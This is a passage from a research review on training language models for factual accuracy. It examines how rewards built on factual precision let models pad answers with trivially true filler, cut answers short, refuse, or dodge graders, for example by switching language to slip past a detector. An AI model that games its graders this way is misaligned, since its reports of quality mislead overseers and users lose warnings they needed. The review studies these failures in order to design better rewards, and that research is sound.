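These experiments support the distinction between random and systematic error better than they support any particular number. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and some Qwen models behave oddly in these tests. One gained 21 points on a mathematics benchmark from completely random rewards, nearly as much as the 29 it gained from correct ones, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

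A model's answers also change during training, which can change a filter's error rate. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Amatya and colleagues tested their filter on answers from models that hadn't trained against it. The b of 0.12 they measured is an average over many kinds of filler, and training would favour the kinds the filter tends to keep.

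### Learning what the assessor expects

If the filter consistently removes a certain kind of relevant claim, the model learns to leave such claims out or disguise them. Egashira and colleagues saw disguise in an extreme test where the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned to do the sums, but later than usual. A model trained against a relevance filter might similarly learn to mention the subject's name in every sentence, because a claim containing that name looks relevant. This is a guess, but the trick would be easy to find by chance.

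Suppose a relevance filter treats corrections of false premises as irrelevant, and someone asks how many days of ibuprofen it takes to cure flu. If all four sampled answers say only that ibuprofen doesn't cure flu, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one of them instead skips the correction and lists facts about flu that the filter keeps, it scores above the mean, and the model becomes more likely to ignore the user's mistake.

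Reference lists create a milder version of the same pressure. If the reward is factual recall, a lithium warning that isn't on the list earns nothing. If there is also any penalty for length, or any chance that the grader will wrongly mark the warning unsupported, the model gets a higher expected reward by leaving it out. A model trained on lists taken from four older models, like those Liu and colleagues collected, would learn to repeat the facts those models listed.

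Even a perfect list wouldn't help with a fact that the model never mentions, because GRPO can only reinforce answers the model has sampled. In Rad and colleagues' theory, GRPO also narrows the range of good answers. When several kinds of answer are acceptable, the kind that was most common before training gradually takes over, so an unusual but useful observation would become rarer even if the grader gave it full credit.

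The closest experimental evidence comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with an LLM grader that checked each answer against a rubric written for that question. For evaluation only, they used a panel of three stronger models from different companies, which allowed them to separate mistakes in applying the rubric from gaps in the rubric itself.

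With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, mistakes in applying the rubric grew during training. Among the criteria that the grader said the model had just begun to satisfy, the share that the whole panel judged unsatisfied rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all the runs, about a fifth of the mistaken credits went to answers that were on the right broad topic but didn't make the specific point the rubric required, a kind of credit that a model can earn with filler.

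The stronger grader didn't solve the other problem. On the medical questions, when panel members compared answers using the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answer 85.8% of the time. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answer 78.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale, training had changed the ratings as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
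|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model's answers became longer, with more claims and more false ones. The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. People can list what a good answer should include, but not everything it should leave out.

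Mahmoud and colleagues call this only a correlation. They ran each configuration only once, and because models did all the judging, some of the preference for shorter answers may come from the panel's bias. A misleading list is also far more harmful than an incomplete one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which reversing the rubrics cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out lowered it only gradually.

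## Do models learn to pad answers with cheap, safe claims?

Some probably do, but nobody has measured it well. Two research groups trained models on factual precision and report that the models drifted towards true statements that did little to answer the question. Neither group counted those statements before and after training. A rough count from a third study shows almost no change, though its training run was short. Other models trained for factuality learned instead to say very little, or to refuse.

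### Meta's experiment

Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. They had it write ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and fine-tuned it on the most precise one. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × B

The first term is roughly factual precision, and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if the original model, acting as judge, rates the answer above its own answer to the same question, and 0 if not. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on B. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

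To see what each term does, the researchers trained versions of the model with some of the terms switched off. They tested each version on six sets of questions that call for long answers, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the original model's. The win rate is the share of those comparisons that the new version won. The averages over the six sets were:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
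|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone removed more than half of the unsupported claims and added six or seven supported ones, yet GPT-4o rated the original model's answers better more often than not. Adding the detail term improved precision and detail again, but the trained model's win rate against the original fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that general statements, true but less pertinent to the question, had inflated both the precision and detail scores. Replacing the detail term with the relevance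 term brought the win rate to 54.4%, with precision 1.6 points lower and one fewer supported claim than when rewarding precision alone. With all three terms and a heavy weight on detail, the win rate dropped below 50% again.

The detail term is surprisingly small for the effect it seems to have had. At λ = 0.01, doubling the supported claims from 20 to 40 adds less than 0.007 to the reward, while winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1. A small difference in reward can still matter in training if it is always in the same direction. But the researchers give no margins of error, so some of the drop from 43.5% to 36.9% may be chance.

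The win rate is also an indirect measure of padding. Chen and colleagues didn't count irrelevant claims, and GPT-4o judged the answers instead of people. It may have disliked something other than padding, and results from another of the team's models suggest that it sometimes did. They trained that model on pairs of answers of similar length, teaching it to prefer the more precise one. Its answers averaged 25.7 supported claims, hardly more than the original model's, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. So a model can have a low win rate without adding many claims, although irrelevant claims could have replaced relevant ones. However, LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, so if answers with 38 true claims usually lose to answers with 23, many of the 38 are probably of little use to the reader.

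The answer about the attorney Leon Wildes, which turned from him to immigration law, shows what such padding can look like. It comes from an early experiment, and the researchers don't say how often the model did this.

The main model, trained with the precision and relevance terms, may still pad its answers a little. Its supported claims increased most on Factory, from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. The questions in this set are so hard that leading models of 2025 got only about 40% of their claims right. The main model had no search engine and had trained only on its own answers, so the additional claims were either facts it had previously left out or general statements that are easy to get right. Factory was also the only one of the six question sets on which it lost to the original model, with a win rate of 47.1%. Padding is one of several faults that would produce this pattern.

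Some safe claims are hard to call irrelevant. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and a yearly number of emergency visits. The trained model left these out and gave the hospital's address. It also wrote that the hospital offers a broad range of specialties and, like many others, played an important part in the response to COVID-19. A relevance filter would probably keep both statements because they are about Bellevue, but they would fit almost any large city hospital.

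### Longer answers usually contain more errors

In Meta's ablation, the version with the detail term made more claims and got a larger share of them right. Longer answers normally have lower precision, the share of claims that are correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. Precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% on the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% on the other subjects.

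They tested three explanations for this. One was that early mistakes lead to later ones, so they made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. The rest was no less accurate, with a precision of 91.2% compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. An unsupported claim was slightly more likely right after another one, but the effect disappeared after a claim or two.

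The researchers also tested whether a model loses accuracy as the text it has to keep track of grows. They had GPT-4o write 200 words on a person's career after a section of 100 to 500 words on another topic. The precision of the career section stayed at about 92.5% regardless of the first section's length.

The amount GPT-4o wrote about one topic did matter. When it wrote 400 words on either a person's early life or their career, its precision averaged 86.0%. When it covered both in one answer, with 200 words on each, precision was 88.3%. The other pairs of topics gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model gives its most reliable facts first, then less certain details.

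A model that has run out of reliable facts can guess, stop, or change the subject. GPT-4o mostly guessed. Zhao and colleagues saw no completely irrelevant statements in its answers, and left the relevance check out of their grader partly for that reason. Training on precision penalizes guessing, but not stopping or changing the subject. General statements about a profession don't run out as quickly as facts about one person, so padding would explain how Meta's model made more claims and was right more often. Better judgment about which facts it knew could also explain some of the rise.

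GPT-4o also had less room to raise its precision by changing the subject than Meta's model did. More than 90% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 26% for the original Llama model on a similar set. As the previous section showed, filler raises precision most when few of a model's other claims are correct.

### A second team sees the same drift

The other report of padding is *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore's precision as the reward. The share of incorrect claims in the model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares answers to ordinary requests, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. Its mathematics and coding scores hardly changed, so the model hadn't become worse at everything.

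The researchers say a model can exploit this reward by adding correct but irrelevant information, or by replacing informative details with broad, trivially true statements. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, instead of the share it supported. The model then produced correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell again.

This is useful support for Meta's finding because a different team used a different model and different training questions. However, the evidence for padding again consists of the researchers' descriptions and examples, and they were comparing this reward with one of their own. The AlpacaEval score also fell much less, from 41.7 to 38.4, when they gave the smaller Qwen3-4B the same training.

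### Counting filler before and after training

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published training methods on the model that Meta had used. FLAME and FactAlign train on answers that a grader has scored in advance. KnowRL and FAITH reward short answers that match a known correct one. The fifth method uses Chen and colleagues' reward with the precision and relevance terms. The study gives the average number of supported claims per answer before and after its relevance filter, and the difference between the two is roughly the number of filler claims:

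| Model | Supported claims, biographies | Of these, filler | Supported claims, fact-seeking instructions | Of these, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.9 | 18.2 | 3.7 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 1.3 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 10.1 | 1.1 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Filler appeared in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies from each method that answers at length, or about two fifths. Among answers from the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward, those with more filler claims tended to score higher on that reward, partly because each filler claim counts as a supported one.

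The clearest example is the model's response when asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model wrote that it might not have any information on Suarez, explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, named three famous ones, and apologised for knowing nothing about Suarez. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, the score for 13 claims that are all supported (13/14). A real biography with 10 of its 20 claims supported would score 10/21, or 0.48. Even if the judge preferred the biography, the relevance term would add just 0.1. In similar answers, the model wrote about the Shaolin Temple instead of a humorist called Shaolin (0.84), and about the origins of Alexandre Hohagen's first name and surname instead of the man himself (0.75).

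These answers came from a first training run without the relevance term. Amatya and colleagues then repeated the training with it, and the table shows the results of that second run.

The examples show that padding raises the reward, much as CORE showed that trivially true claims inflate factuality scores. But the table gives little sign that training made the model pad more. After training with Chen and colleagues' reward, filler fell from 1.4 to 1.1 claims per biography. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained filler, which is at the bottom of the range for methods that give long answers.

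On the fact-seeking instructions, filler rose from 4.0 to 4.4 claims per answer, or from 20% to 25% of the supported claims. This might be an early sign of learned padding, but Amatya and colleagues don't test whether the increase could be due to chance. Their annotators also confirmed only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels. If that rate applies here, the real increase was about 0.2 claims. Their first run, without the relevance term, averaged about 4.8 filler claims on nearly the same instructions, so the term may have reduced filler slightly.

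The training was also too limited to rule out learned padding. It lasted 400 steps, 11% of the length of Meta's, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly rose in the first run, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, and the second run was similar. Because neither run raised the reward much, they can't show whether a model would learn to raise it by padding. A much better test would be to apply the relevance filter, with human checks, to answers from each version in Meta's ablation.

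Amatya and colleagues also tested FactAlign's released model, which its original developers had trained in full on a different Llama model. They graded answers from before and after training with SAFE, which discards irrelevant claims. The number of claims per answer barely changed, from about 46 to 45, while the number of supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. Both before and after training, SAFE labelled about 0.8 claims per answer neither supported nor unsupported, and these are presumably the ones it discarded as irrelevant. So the model became somewhat more accurate without adding noticeably more filler. FactAlign's training also used SAFE's scores, under which a claim gets no credit if SAFE recognises it as irrelevant.

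### Saying less, or nothing at all

Models can also raise precision by leaving out doubtful claims instead of adding safe ones, and several learned to do so. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from passages supplied with them. The reward was the share of sentences in the answer that the passages supported. During training, that share rose from 87% to 99%, while the answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of words copied from the passages in runs of five or more rose from 39% to 73%, because a copied sentence is almost certain to count as supported. The answers also got worse, containing 27.6% of the expected short answers, down from 45.5%.

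Meta's model didn't shorten its answers in the same way, possibly because its reward was different. A single supported sentence earned the full reward in this experiment, but a single supported claim earns only 1/2 on the first term of Meta's reward, S/(T + 1). Meta's model also had no passages to copy from.

Pham and colleagues also counted "vacuous" sentences, which their checker accepts from the question alone. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous in reply to a question about a song. The share of these sentences fell slightly under the plain reward, from 21.5% to 18.1%. It rose to 28.5% when they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and to 67.4% when they penalised copying instead.

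Refusals, rather than learned padding, could account for most of those increases if the checker counts refusals as vacuous. The share of answers that were refusals rose at the same time, from 6.1% to 14.7% with the first penalty and to 64.5% with the second. Results from two Llama models support this explanation. With the first penalty, their refusals fell slightly on average over five sets of questions, and their share of vacuous sentences rose by at most slightly more than one percentage point.

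*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from the Chinese company Baidu, reports another case of a model saying less, which the researchers call a "less-is-better" strategy. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with FActScore as the only measure of factuality in its reward. On one set of questions, the model's precision rose from 0.53 to 0.65 and recall fell from 0.50 to 0.47. On two other sets, it won only about 30% of comparisons with the starting model.

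As another baseline for its method, the Baidu team trained a version whose reward also rose with the number of claims. This had the opposite effect to Meta's detail term, with win rates of 70.3% and 61.5%. One possible reason is that the Baidu team's model had more room to add useful facts. Its recall on LongFact implies about 26 supported claims per answer before training, while Meta's model already gave about 37 on questions from the same benchmark. A reward for detail may therefore improve a model that says too little but encourage padding in one that already says enough.

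A shorter answer can also be an improvement. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for an answer with no detected errors and 0 for any other. The model's biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of what the model dropped was wrong. When the penalty for departing from the original model was too weak, however, the model learned to give overly short and uninformative answers.

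The extreme form of shortening is refusal. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

so refusing pays better whenever p is below 2/3. In four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model was refusing 97 to 100% of questions by the end of training. But in a fifth, which combined preliminary supervised training with a lower learning rate, it refused only 0.2%, although the reward favoured refusal just as much. The same is probably true of padding, where an incentive alone doesn't tell us whether a model will learn to act on it during a particular training run.

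KnowRL's released model shows how refusing to answer can look like better factuality. On 500 short questions, its refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% after training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because that figure excludes refused questions.

FAITH produced the shortest answers, with biographies falling from an average of 274 words to three. The drop happened in the preliminary stage, when the model learned from examples with very short answers. Reinforcement learning then left the length at three words, so it doesn't seem to have caused the drop.

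The preliminary stage also explains a change that could look like padding learned from Chen and colleagues' reward. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model's answers were almost five times as long as the original model's, and it declined 41% of the questions instead of 81%. But the refusal rate had already fallen to 42% before reinforcement learning began. Comparing a finished model only with the original can therefore make earlier changes look like effects of the reward.

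### Leading models in 2026

The models in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o, which Zhao and colleagues tested but did not train. There is evidence that much larger models write more than they need to, but no evidence that a factuality reward causes this.

*Legal Research Bench (2026)* compares AI agents' answers to legal questions with expert answers that average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, and only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the experts. Based on a sample of the answers, the paper describes the extra length as "largely structural and expository rather than substantive". The agents added headings, worked through undisputed points, and recited background the question didn't require.

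Models that wrote more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The creators think this is because more capable models also write more, not because length itself helps. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score and averaged about 990 words, less than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's average. Neither model is its developer's latest. The unnecessary background in the answers could come from ordinary legal style or from training on feedback from raters who like answers that look thorough.

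*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much? (2026)* introduced YapBench, a benchmark with a live leaderboard that tracks how much chatbots write when a brief answer would be enough. It too does not identify the cause of the excess length. To test whether factuality training is the cause, researchers would need answers from the same model before and after that training, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

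OpenAI's 2025 comparison of its own models comes closer to answering this question. GPT-5's reasoning version made slightly fewer correct claims per response than o3, so it didn't achieve its lower error rate by adding correct, relevant claims. But if OpenAI used the grader described in GPT-5's system card, irrelevant claims were discarded before counting, so neither model's total would include any filler.

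## Which reward designs discourage padding, and what do they cost?

Several designs stop one kind of padding from raising a model's score, but each still lets another kind raise it. Almost none of the researchers who proposed these designs counted irrelevant claims before and after training. The drawbacks are easier to see. Trained models often leave out correct facts, and a filter strict enough to remove filler can also remove a warning the user needed.

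### Removing obvious and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily a model can inflate its factual precision. They wrote sample biographies in two bad styles. One contains only statements that are true of nearly everyone, such as "Adil Rami can move". The other repeats one easy fact in different words, such as that Rami plays football. They had Mistral-7B write more biographies in each style, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results. The precision scores, in percent, were:

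| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

FActScore gave both models' uninformative biographies scores above 80%. SAFE's relevance check didn't help, probably because even a trivial claim like "Adil Rami can move" is about the biography's subject. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added uninformative sentences. With fewer than ten added sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

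CORE is their remedy. It runs after a grader has extracted the claims and before it verifies them, and it keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight:

maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is 1 for a claim that CORE keeps and 0 for one it drops. No claim in the set may entail another, and a minimum share of the claims must follow from the sentences they came from. The weight w measures how surprising a claim is:

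w = −log P(claim | statements true of almost anyone)

For biographies, the researchers listed nine generic statements, including "X breathes" and "X is famous". A small language model estimates a claim's probability given each statement, and CORE uses the highest estimate. CORE drops any claim that follows from the list.

Suppose an answer makes five claims about Rami, with these invented probabilities:

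| Claim | Probability | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rami is a person | 1.00 | 0 | Dropped as obvious |
| Rami is a footballer | 0.05 | 3.0 | Dropped, follows from the French claim |
| Rami plays football | 0.05 | 3.0 | Dropped, follows from the French claim |
| Rami is a French footballer | 0.01 | 4.6 | Kept |
| Rami was born in 1975 (false) | 0.02 | 3.9 | Kept |

Ordinary precision is 4/5, or 0.80. With CORE it is 1/2, or 0.50.

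CORE lowered the scores of Mistral's ordinary biographies by less than five points. But on medical questions graded with SAFE, it lowered the score for ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, so the medical claims it removed were true more often than the ones it kept.

A claim can be surprising but irrelevant. "Leon Wildes is a person" doesn't make any detail of immigration law likely, so CORE would probably keep the filler that Meta's model wrote about Wildes. Jiang and colleagues offer a fix that multiplies each claim's weight by a yes-or-no judgment of whether the sentence it came from is relevant, but they don't report how much this helps. Without it, only the people who write the list of obvious statements decide what is worth saying. Jiang and colleagues also tested CORE only for scoring answers, and a model trained against it might learn to write obscure facts about anything.

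Pham and colleagues' test for vacuous sentences has the same gap, although it compares each sentence with the user's question instead of a general list. It wouldn't catch sentences about immigration law either, because the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" doesn't imply them.

### Asking a judge which answer is better

Meta's reward adds 0.1 for relevance when an LLM judge prefers an answer to the original model's. Amatya and colleagues found that the factuality term dominates this bonus.

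Suppose an answer has ten claims, five of them supported. Meta's precision term, which adds one to the number of claims, gives it 5/11, or 0.45. Adding three true filler claims raises that to 8/14, or 0.57. This gain of 0.12 exceeds the 0.1 the judge awards for winning the comparison, so the padded answer scores higher even if it loses a comparison the original would have won. If 18 of 20 claims were supported, the model would need about 49 true filler claims to make up for losing. The judge therefore has the least influence on subjects the model knows little about, where padding raises the score most.

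Giving the judge's choice more weight would penalize padding more, but it would also give more influence to everything else that affects that choice. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using only a judge's 0–10 rating of overall quality as the reward, the share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

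Wang and colleagues wanted to stop answers from shrinking, the opposite problem to padding. They asked a judge to compare the trained model's answer with the original model's on information density, ignoring accuracy, but the number of claims hardly increased. They suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. If so, accuracy affected the judge's choices despite its instructions, and tone or layout might similarly affect a judge asked about relevance.

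The comparison also depends on the reference answer. If the original model pads, an answer with slightly less padding can win. The judge and the original model therefore both influence the standard of relevance.

### A checklist written in advance

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* rewards a model for covering a list of facts drawn up before training. For each question, the Baidu team had the base model write eight answers, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the supported ones. They then removed duplicates and unimportant facts. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced an average of 38 true claims per question to a list of 11.

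The reward has three main parts:

- **Recall** is the share of the listed facts that the answer states correctly.
- **Checklist precision** is the share of the listed facts it addresses that it gets right.
- **Truthfulness** is the average score that a separate model gives to all the claims in the answer.

The best version gave these weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Smaller terms cover format, general quality and length.

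Filler claims that aren't on the list of facts don't increase recall, but they can still raise the average truthfulness score. Suppose an answer has 20 claims with an average of 0.85, about the level at the start of training. Adding five filler claims that each score 1 would raise the average to 0.88 and the reward by 0.015, while adding one more fact from the list would raise the reward by about 0.023 through recall. At an average of 0.95, the level reached by the end of training, the same five filler claims would add only 0.005. The gain from padding therefore shrinks as the model improves, but it doesn't disappear. The length penalty does little to discourage padding because it starts at 850 tokens (pieces of words), and the answers settled at around 700.

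The researchers compared versions with different weights. Precision here is the FActScore result on biographies, and the win rates are against the base model:

| Reward | Precision | Recall, LongWiki | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 0.66 | – | – |
| Checklist terms only | 48.8% | 0.68 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| All three | 61.2% | 0.68 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
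| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.37 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but cut recall nearly in half. The checklist prevented that loss, which is good evidence that a checklist can stop a model from saying too little.

The evidence that this reward design stops padding is much weaker. The paper defines an ideal answer in terms of facts relevant to the question, but its recall measure counts any supported claims up to a fixed number. The judge used to calculate the win rates ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so it might have preferred a padded answer. In the published example, about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the trained model corrected her birth date and Oxford college, but it also added sections on public speaking, professional networks and philanthropy that would fit many prominent lawyers.

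The base model supplies the facts, and the importance filter determines which ones count. As with other fixed lists, a useful fact missing from the list earns no credit. Once the lists exist, though, computing the rewards is fast, taking 127 seconds per training step compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore.

### A composite reward for short and long answers

Wang and colleagues train one model on both short and long questions. A short answer scores 1 if correct, 0 if wrong and 0.1 if the model declines to answer, so declining has the higher expected score only when the model has less than a 10% chance of being right. Long answers get the reward described earlier, in which an answer loses the whole point for one unsupported claim and a plain answer loses 0.2 for low information density.

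The density penalty is meant to prevent short, evasive answers, but it can also encourage padding. Suppose a plain answer has a 60% chance of containing no errors. After the full density penalty, its expected reward is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The model could remove the penalty by adding ten claims that the judge accepts as relevant. If each addition has a 98% chance of passing, the expected reward rises to 0.60 × 0.98¹⁰, or 0.49. At 95% each, it falls to 0.36. Adding detail therefore raises the expected reward only when each claim is very likely to pass, and only the judge's view of what is relevant keeps out filler.

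The models wrote less. On 100 biography prompts, Qwen3-4B went from 16.6 claims per answer to 8.0, while the share that were correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. Correct claims rose from about five per answer to six, so the model mostly dropped errors. On LongFact, however, it went from 22.6 claims per answer to 14.7, and correct claims fell from about 20 to 14. The researchers didn't measure relevance separately, so we can't tell whether the six correct claims lost per answer were ones readers wanted or filler.

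They also tried rewarding the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. This made the answers longer but, of the options they compared, gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks.

### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues propose a simpler reward. An LLM compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives it 0 if the documents contradict anything in it, and 1 otherwise. Adding a claim can never raise this reward. If each of ten filler claims has a 99% chance of passing, together they reduce the answer's chance of earning the point by about a tenth.

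Adding ten useful claims doesn't raise the reward either, so the reward gives the model no reason to be informative. That reason has to come from a penalty for departing from the original model, so the original model's habits largely determine what stays in the answer. The model can also still increase its expected reward by replacing a relevant claim with a platitude. If the relevant claim has a 70% chance of passing and the platitude has a 99% chance, the replacement makes the answer about 1.4 times as likely to earn the point.

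To save time, the researchers collected the documents for each question before training, using an existing answer as the search query. A false claim about another subject may be especially likely to pass because none of those documents mentions it.

The published results are nevertheless the best for any design compared directly with a precision reward. The share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell to 37.5%, slightly lower than with the VeriScore reward, and its AlpacaEval score fell by less than a point, compared with more than 12 points with VeriScore. On short questions about less familiar subjects, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

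Making the score binary doesn't seem to be enough to protect answer quality, which still suffered when the researchers turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a pass mark of 0.5. They credit the combination of a binary score and a check of the whole answer. Their stopping rule may also have helped. They say they ended training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model they report had lost 23% on AlpacaEval. The rule either didn't apply to that model or took effect too late, which makes the comparison less fair. Their only measure of relevance was the judge's preferences on general benchmarks.

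### Training the model to leave out what it doubts

*Only Say What You Know* avoids a factuality reward altogether. Its method, calibration-aware generation, has four steps:

1. **Reason.** The model thinks through a question and writes an answer.
2. **Label.** VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step is "reliable" if enough of them are supported.
3. **Rewrite.** GPT-5 removes or softens the parts of the answer that came from unreliable steps, without adding information.
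4. **Train.** The model learns to produce the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. Smaller models then learn further from a larger one.

The method doesn't optimize the model for a score, so it doesn't reward adding filler. But it doesn't remove existing filler either, and it can increase filler's share of the answer. If an answer has ten relevant claims and three true filler claims, and the rewrite drops five of the relevant claims as doubtful, filler rises from 3 of 13 claims to 3 of 8.

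Qwen3-14B's precision rose from 62.7% to 72.5% on average across five benchmarks, while its recall fell from 79.9% to 78.8%. Its answers became 61% shorter, so much of the missing text may have been of little use. But this recall measure is capped at K supported claims, so an answer can lose facts beyond that number without its score falling. The researchers compared general chatbot answers for fluency, coherence and accuracy, but not for relevance.

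### Have other teams reproduced the results?

The same paper also tested two of its rivals, Meta's reward and the all-or-nothing reward. For the all-or-nothing design, its results on biographies differ sharply from the original ones, even though both teams trained Qwen3-8B:

| Study | Precision before training | Precision after all-or-nothing training |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 23.8% | 54.2% |
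| *Only Say What You Know* | 30.7% | 29.6% |

The two studies used different training questions and graders, and the second was testing a competitor to its own method. The failed reproduction therefore suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the training setup, but it doesn't prove that the original result was wrong.

Meta's reward has had similar results. In the same tests, it left Qwen3-8B's average precision almost unchanged, at 60.3% compared with 60.2% before training. Amatya and colleagues also rebuilt it and found only a small improvement on biographies, which depended on the choice of K. Chen, Asai and colleagues got a large improvement from VeriScore, but they rewarded precision alone.

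*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) reports a second test of CORE, on existing biographies from 12 models. CORE reduced the average number of claims from 43 to 24 but changed the average FActScore only from 33.0% to 32.3%, which suggests that it does little harm to ordinary biographies. The test was not independent, because two of the three researchers had also worked on CORE. No independent team appears to have reproduced the checklist, composite or calibration-aware results.

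### The cost of a strict filter

The main objection to strict relevance filtering is that it can punish useful claims the user didn't ask for, such as the lithium warning and the flu correction. The designs treat these claims differently from filler, but not always in a helpful way. If they work as described, the likely results are:

| Design | Filler about immigration law | Lithium warning | Flu correction |
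|---|---|---|---|
| Strict relevance filter | No credit | No credit | Probably no credit |
| CORE, without its relevance option | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| Judge's comparison | Penalty if the judge objects | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| Checklist | Raises truthfulness only | Raises truthfulness only, unless listed | Raises truthfulness only, unless listed |
| All or nothing | No gain | No gain | Gain, if the documents contradict the user's premise |
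| Calibration-aware generation | Stays if reliable | Stays if reliable | Stays if reliable |

A grader need not penalize every claim that a relevance filter rejects. Suppose seven of ten relevant claims are supported, and the model adds a warning that the filter rejects. If the grader counts the warning in the total but gives it no credit, precision falls from 0.70 to 0.64. If the grader ignores the warning, precision stays at 0.70, even if the warning is false. A grader could instead check the rejected claims and count only the false ones against the answer, so that a true warning would leave the score at 0.70 and a false one would lower it to 0.64. Filler would no longer raise the score, but the model would still gain nothing by including the warning.

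Another option is to give important additions separate credit, through expert-written criteria or the "vital" and "okay" labels that NIST uses. This works for warnings that someone anticipated. It also requires people to agree on what is important, and they often don't.

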